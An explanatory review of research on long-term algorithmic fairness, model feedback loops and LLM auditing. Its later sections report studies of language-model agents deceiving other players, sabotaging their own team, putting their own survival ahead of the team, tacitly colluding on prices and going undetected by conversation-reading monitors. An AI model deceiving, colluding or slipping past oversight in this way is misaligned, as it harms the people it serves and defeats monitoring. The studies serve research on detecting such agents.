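A lender's decisions can change how many people in each group are qualified. Suppose that an unqualified applicant who is refused a loan becomes qualified with probability 0.1 in either group, and that a loan raises this to 0.3 in group A but only to 0.2 in group B. If the lender approves half of the unqualified applicants in A and all of them in B, the overall probability of becoming qualified, a, is 0.2 in both groups, and 67% of each group ends up qualified. Equal approval rates would leave a permanently smaller share of B qualified,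 so in this example a policy has to treat the groups differently to equalize qualifications in the long run.

Rateike and colleagues apply the same reasoning to several credit-score levels. They represent each group as a Markov chain, a process in which next period's score depends only on the present score and fixed probabilities. The lender's approval rule affects those probabilities. They use an optimizer to search for the rule that earns the most in the long run while keeping the equal opportunity gap below a limit. They consider only rules under which people can eventually move from any score to any other and the population doesn't cycle, since these conditions guarantee a single long-run result.

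They tested the method on American credit scores divided into four levels, with assumed rules for how scores change. The policy led to the same long-run distribution from all ten random starting populations, and earned slightly less than a lender that ignored fairness. A lender that retrained its model at every step for immediate fairness achieved it by approving everyone. However, the long-run policy could be unfair before reaching its target, and people who apply during that period may never benefit from the later equality.

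The method requires the probabilities of moving between scores and is sensitive to small errors in them. In the later conference version, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) estimated them from 5,278 records based on a dataset about reoffending. With the limit on the gap set at 0.01, a policy based on the true probabilities reached a long-run gap of 0.009, but one based on the estimates reached 0.070. Starting from the estimates and updating the policy with new data reduced the gap to 0.010. In practice, each update could take years, because a lender has to wait to see who repays. The historical data in this test were also simulated, so real records could lead to larger errors.

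### Models trained on earlier models' outputs

A feedback loop can also make a system less fair without changing anyone's circumstances, if a model's mistakes become the next model's training data. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) measures this effect in successive generations of image models. In one experiment, each classifier learned from labels produced by the previous classifier. In another, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images.

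They trained 40 generations of classifiers on two datasets of digits, which they coloured to create artificial groups. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15%. On the harder dataset, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds both grew by about 0.2. The generators deteriorated faster. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the minority gender group's share of the generated images eventually fell to zero.

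An auditor could miss these errors if the test labels came from an earlier model. When Wyllie and colleagues checked each classifier against labels from the one before it, accuracy was close to 100% and the equalized odds gap was close to zero. They could see the errors only when they used the original labels. A company could have the same problem if it retrains and tests its model on its own past decisions.

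Mixing in equal amounts of real data slowed the decline considerably. Wyllie and colleagues also chose training batches with similar numbers of examples from each combination of group and label. This made classifiers fairer on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace, a dataset of faces from seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few usable images of the smaller groups.

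These experiments need fewer assumptions than the lending and pricing simulations because the models actually learned from one another's errors. The main assumption is how much of the training data comes from earlier models. Wyllie and colleagues describe their setup as a worst case, since all the synthetic data come from the previous generation. The speed of the decline is therefore weak evidence of how quickly real systems would deteriorate.

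### When the assumed response decides the result

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and which policy works better under stated rules, but not whether real people and firms follow those rules. Changing the rules can also change which policy works better.

In the workshop paper, Rateike and colleagues tried three assumptions about how lending decisions affect credit scores. In the first, only approved applicants' scores change. In the second, rejected applicants work to improve their scores, and in the third, they become discouraged and their scores fall. The choice of assumption had a large effect on the results, and the length of the simulation also mattered. Under the first assumption, a policy that maximized people's ability to repay was fairer than the equal opportunity policy for about 40 steps, then became much less fair. If a step is a year, a lender would need decades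 of records to see this reversal.

Palit and colleagues model a different response, in which groups that a lender often refuses gradually stop applying. When the learning program had to satisfy equal opportunity, it met the requirement early and then behaved much like a profit-maximizer. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the program instead had to reduce the wealth gap between men and women, nearly everyone received a loan and the lender kept two thirds of its maximum profit.

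That result depends on what happens to borrowers who default. In the simulator of Palit and colleagues, a default costs the lender money but never reduces the borrower's wealth. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, a default also lowers the borrower's score, so generous lending can do harm. To choose between these assumptions, researchers would need to follow real borrowers after they default. They would also need evidence from real insurers to learn whether a fairness tax would lead insurers to lower prices for poorer customers or raise them for richer ones.

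## What the workshops and position papers argue

Farnadi has also helped organize a series of workshops on algorithmic fairness and co-written several position papers. These papers, few of which report experiments, argue for a change in what researchers study. The more recent ones are about language models, some on fairness between groups and others on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

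### The 2023 workshop and its series

Awa Dieng, Miriam Rateike, Farnadi, Ferdinando Fioretto and Jessica Schrouff organized *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 15 December 2023. The abstract for the 2024 workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, describes the 2023 theme as the "temporal aspects" of fairness. None of the 35 papers listed in the 2023 programme are by Farnadi, so they reflect the field's work at the time rather than Farnadi's own views.

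Rateike and colleagues gave a contributed talk on their method for finding policies that are fair in the long run. In a shorter spotlight talk on their paper *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, Zezulka and Genin argued that standard fairness methods are backward-looking and so ill-suited to predicting a system's effects on society. The lending model of Liu and colleagues shows the same problem.

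The series began in 2020 with a workshop on causality and interpretability, according to the dblp bibliography. Farnadi's name appears from the second edition on.

| Theme | Conference | Farnadi's role |
|---|---|---|
| Causality and robustness | NeurIPS, December 2021, online | Co-editor of the proceedings |
| Causality and privacy | NeurIPS, December 2022, New Orleans and online | Co-organizer, co-editor of the proceedings |
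| Time | NeurIPS, December 2023 | Co-organizer |
| Metrics and evaluation | NeurIPS, December 2024, Vancouver | Co-organizer |
| Alignment procedures and agentic systems | ICLR, 26 April 2026 | Co-organizer, co-author of one paper |

In 2024 the organizers asked how fairness metrics designed for predictions could apply to systems that generate text. An auditor can compare a lender's approval rates because each decision is a yes or a no, but a chatbot's answers offer no obvious equivalent to compare. The 2026 workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*, extended the question to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. By then, long-term fairness was one of nine suggested topics in Dieng's 2026 call for papers.

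### How one disparity can lead to others

Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position: Cracking the Code of Cascading Disparity Towards Marginalized Communities*, argue that researchers should stop treating the disadvantages of marginalized groups as separate problems. They focus on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They list eight disparities that a marginalized group may face compared with the majority: a cruder internal representation, worse performance, weaker privacy, less robustness to small input changes, more invented facts, outputs that are harder to explain, more arbitrary outputs and weaker safety protections.

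The argument is that a marginalized group usually has few examples in the training data, and these differ from the majority's and may also vary a lot among themselves. A foundation model converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is meant to capture its important features. With few and varied examples, the model learns embeddings that make members of the group look more alike than they are.

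Farnadi and colleagues trace the other seven disparities to this flattening. A model with crude embeddings makes more errors about the group. It may also memorize individual examples instead of learning general patterns, which makes personal data easier for an attacker to extract. Small changes in wording can alter its outputs, and its uncertainty makes invented details more likely.

Unequal speech recognition can lead to unequal advice. In a hypothetical clinic, a voice assistant mishears 5% of requests from group A and 20% from group B. For both groups, it gives bad advice on half of the requests it mishears and 2% of the rest. Group A then gets bad advice 4.4% of the time and group B 11.6%. A test with typed requests would miss this disparity because it would find a rate of 2% for both groups.

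Attempts to fix one disparity provide the best evidence that the disparities interact. Farnadi and colleagues cite studies of differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one person's data, partly by adding noise during training. The technique reduces accuracy most for marginalized groups, so improving privacy widens the performance gap. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can have a similar effect.

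These studies support individual links, but they do not establish that poor representations cause the other disparities. A shortage of data could separately cause crude embeddings, memorization and invented facts, and better embeddings would then not fix the other problems. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by improving a group's embeddings without adding data and then measuring the other seven disparities. The position paper does not include such an experiment, but it calls for metrics that measure the quality of representations directly, which the experiment would need.

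This argument is about fairness between groups, mostly within a single model at one time. The cascade would become a feedback loop if people the model served badly stopped using it and so supplied even less data for the next version. Palit and colleagues found something similar in their lending simulation, where groups that a lender often refused gradually stopped applying.

### Alignment among agents that interact

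Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, similarly criticise alignment research for studying connected problems separately. Farnadi is the last of the four authors. They distinguish three kinds of alignment. Objective alignment means agents work towards their assigned task and make their aims compatible. Value alignment means they respect basic human values, such as protecting life. Preferential alignment means each agent follows the wishes of the people it acts for.

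In their example, AI agents acting for an aid charity, two national governments and a logistics company negotiate the delivery of medical supplies after an earthquake. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government favours its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down.

This can also become a fairness problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 medical kits for 600 injured people in one country and 400 in another. The first government's agent knows more about the available flights and secures 800 kits. Every kit arrives, and that agent has done what its government wanted, but the first country has 1.33 kits per injured person and the second has 0.5. Testing each agent alone might not reveal the problem, because the split depends on how the agents bargain with each other.

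The argument for treating alignment as "a dynamic and social process" has two main premises, that agents in a group differ in their information, abilities and aims, and that these differences can change how the group behaves. The evidence for the second is mostly about humans. People rely too much on confident colleagues, conform to a leader's views, hide information from rivals and feel less responsible when a group makes the decision. If AI agents behave similarly, a group of them may act against human values even though each agent seemed aligned when tested alone.

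The comparison with humans is the argument's weak point. A language model has no career to protect, and it may defer to others for different reasons than an employee does. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and call the human findings hypotheses to test. They also cite one result about AI agents that fits their argument well. In a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues, pricing agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Firms whose agents do this may be satisfied with the profits while their customers pay more.

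Carichon and colleagues recommend studying the three kinds of alignment together, building simulations to measure misalignment among interacting agents, and making it possible to trace who is responsible for a group's decision. They also suggest remedies from social science, such as sharing information more equally and reducing the difference between winners' and losers' rewards. They test none of these on AI agents.

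### The Werewolf experiment

Three of the same authors later ran a simulation of this kind. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), with Farnadi again as last author, had language models play Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles. The eight players are two Werewolves and a Village team of four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor.

Each night, the Werewolves choose a player to eliminate, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player from elimination. Each day, the players discuss for up to eight speaking turns and then vote secretly on whom to exile. The Village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when there are as many of them as remaining Village players.

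The experimenters gave one player a different objective from the rest of its team. An individualistic player's only objective was its own survival, and a malevolent player's was to make its own team lose. They tested both objectives in each of the four roles with four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. They ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model, for a total of 960 games with a misaligned player, and compared them with games in which every player had the normal objective.

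The Village won about 71% of the normal games. A malevolent player on the Village team significantly reduced this win rate in all twelve combinations of role and model. The largest drop, 57 percentage points, came from a malevolent Seer, who can gain the others' trust by reporting some true findings and then accuse innocent players.

An individualistic player on the Village team reduced the win rate by about 14 points on average, but the evidence is weaker. Only one of the twelve comparisons, with Qwen as the Doctor, was statistically significant. With 30 games per combination, even large differences are uncertain. When Llama's Doctor became individualistic, the Village's win rate fell from 67% to 40%, but the 95% confidence intervals were 49–81% and 25–58%.

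The Doctor's choices changed more clearly than the results did. Qwen's Doctor protected itself 5.7% of the time with the normal objective and 38% of the time with the individualistic one. For Gemma's Doctor, the rate rose from 15.3% to 70.3%. Individualistic players also revealed less, but this did not significantly improve their survival, perhaps because silence looks suspicious in this game. The abstract of *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the work, reports that misaligned agents often achieved their own objectives, a claim that the later survival result qualifies.

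A different objective did not always hurt the player's own team. An individualistic Werewolf reduced the Village's win rate to 40% with Gemma and 33% with Qwen, so the Werewolves won more often than usual. A Werewolf can survive to the end only if its team wins, so its selfish aim largely matches the team's.

### What the other players could detect

Fauchard and colleagues also examined whether anyone could tell that a player had a different objective. They converted the reasoning that each model wrote privately before speaking into embeddings and used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters. The clusters matched the three objectives well, except that individualistic and normal Werewolves were hard to separate. They ran the same analysis on the public statements and found mostly overlap.

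In another test, the experimenters asked the players twice a day whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning a player whose real objective differed from the usual one for its role. For every model, role and objective, the other players said there was no Rogue more than 90% of the time. The experimenters may have encouraged this answer by telling players to reply "None" if everyone seemed to be following their normal objective, and not to count a Werewolf's ordinary deception. Still, the result suggests that a monitor that reads only the agents' conversation could miss a misaligned agent.

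### How far the game supports the argument

The experiment supports part of the 2025 position paper. One agent with a different aim can do a lot of damage, and it can do more when its role gives it better information, as Carichon and colleagues expected from studies of human groups. The damage is also hard to see in the group's conversation.

But the experimenters wrote the misaligned objectives into the prompts, so the game does not test the position paper's more distinctive claim that interaction can make agents misaligned when nobody has told them to be. Researchers could test this by giving the agents ordinary objectives, running them alone and in groups, and checking whether the groups behave worse.

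In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put agents based on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. When all the agents had compatible goals, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents and 19.31% in mixed groups. This is evidence that agents can deceive without being told to. It is less clear that interaction caused the deception, since the model might already tend to mislead.

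Neither experiment measures fairness between groups. Fauchard and colleagues gave the players random four-character codes as names, to avoid a gender bias that earlier researchers had found in such games. A study of fairness could instead give innocent players names associated with men or women and compare how often the others vote to exile them.

### Why an audit may need more than fixed prompts

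*Auditing Is Not Evaluating*, another position paper Mila lists among Farnadi's publications, is about how to examine language models before or during use in high-stakes settings. An evaluation measures how a model performs on some task, while an audit is meant to help people judge whether a particular system is acceptable in actual use. *Auditing large language models* (2023) adds that an audit should be systematic and independent, and the auditor should report the results to the people concerned.

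*Auditing Is Not Evaluating* argues that testing a model on a fixed list of prompts can overstate its robustness, because real users adapt to the answers they get. It calls for evidence that is dynamic, sensitive to context, affordable and reliable, and divides an audit into four parts: scope, interactor, evaluator and output. To illustrate these parts, suppose a city wants a chatbot to tell residents whether they qualify for a housing benefit, and an auditor has to judge whether it serves native and second-language speakers equally well.

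The scope sets out what the auditor is judging. Here it covers one version of the chatbot, the documents it can search, and the two groups of residents. The city also agrees not to launch the chatbot if second-language speakers end up with wrong advice at a rate more than 5 percentage points higher than native speakers do.

The interactor produces the conversations. A static test would send the chatbot a list of questions and mark its first answers. Suppose 20% of these are wrong for both native and second-language speakers, so the test finds no gap. In real use, people can object to a wrong answer or explain their situation again. If native speakers get 80% of the wrong answers corrected and second-language speakers only 40%, the final advice is wrong for 4% of the first group and 12% of the second. The auditor can find this 8-point gap only by continuing the conversations past the first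 answer.

Recruited residents could do that, or a second language model could simulate them more cheaply. But a model might notice errors that a real person would miss, and then the audit would understate the gap. As in the lending and pricing simulations, the result depends on an assumption about how people respond.

The evaluator decides whether the final advice is right. A caseworker can check it against the benefit rules. Another language model could do this faster, but the use of language models as judges is contested, according to Fauchard and colleagues, who faced a similar choice when analysing their players' statements.

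The city will base its decision on the output. With 300 conversations per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 12 points. This includes the 5-point limit, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the chatbot fails. With 1,200 conversations per group, the interval is about 6 to 10 points, and the chatbot clearly fails. If a caseworker needs five minutes to check each conversation, the larger sample takes 200 hours instead of 50, so the design has to take the budget into account.

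An auditor could save money by concentrating on the kinds of question that have already gone wrong. This finds more failures but doesn't measure how common they are among residents. The worst-case gap in a Wasserstein audit has the same limitation, so the auditor would still need a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate the gap among residents.

### The case for static tests

A fixed list of questions with known answers costs little to run, and a developer can repeat it after every update. It also makes chatbots easier to compare because they all answer the same questions, whereas in a live conversation each chatbot's replies change what the user writes next. Other researchers can check the result by running the same list.

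*Auditing Is Not Evaluating* responds to part of this by requiring dynamic audits to be affordable and reliable too. Its main reply is that evaluation tools can mislead when used for audits. The city's static test correctly measured the chatbot's first answers, but the city needed to know what advice residents would end up with. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) independently make a similar argument about alignment in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. After examining eleven alignment benchmarks, they conclude that a claim about a model, a response, an interaction or a deployment needs evidence from the same level.

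Static results can also be less comparable than they look. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a model may answer a question correctly but fail a slightly reworded version, and that changes in the test set-up can reverse the ranking of two models. These findings support the claim that static prompts can overstate robustness. But a developer could deal with rewording by adding many versions of each question to a fixed list, so the rewording result is a weaker argument for live conversations than the housing example, where the gap appears only after the first answer.

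Repeatability also has limits. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* points out that a model on a company's servers can change while the prompts and testing code stay the same. Its proposed remedy is itself a small static test, a set of fixed checks that show whether the model still behaves as it did. The city could run them every week after the launch and repeat the expensive conversations when the results change. The checks would not detect a change in the residents, so the city would also need to repeat the conversations if, for example, many new second-language speakers began to use the service.
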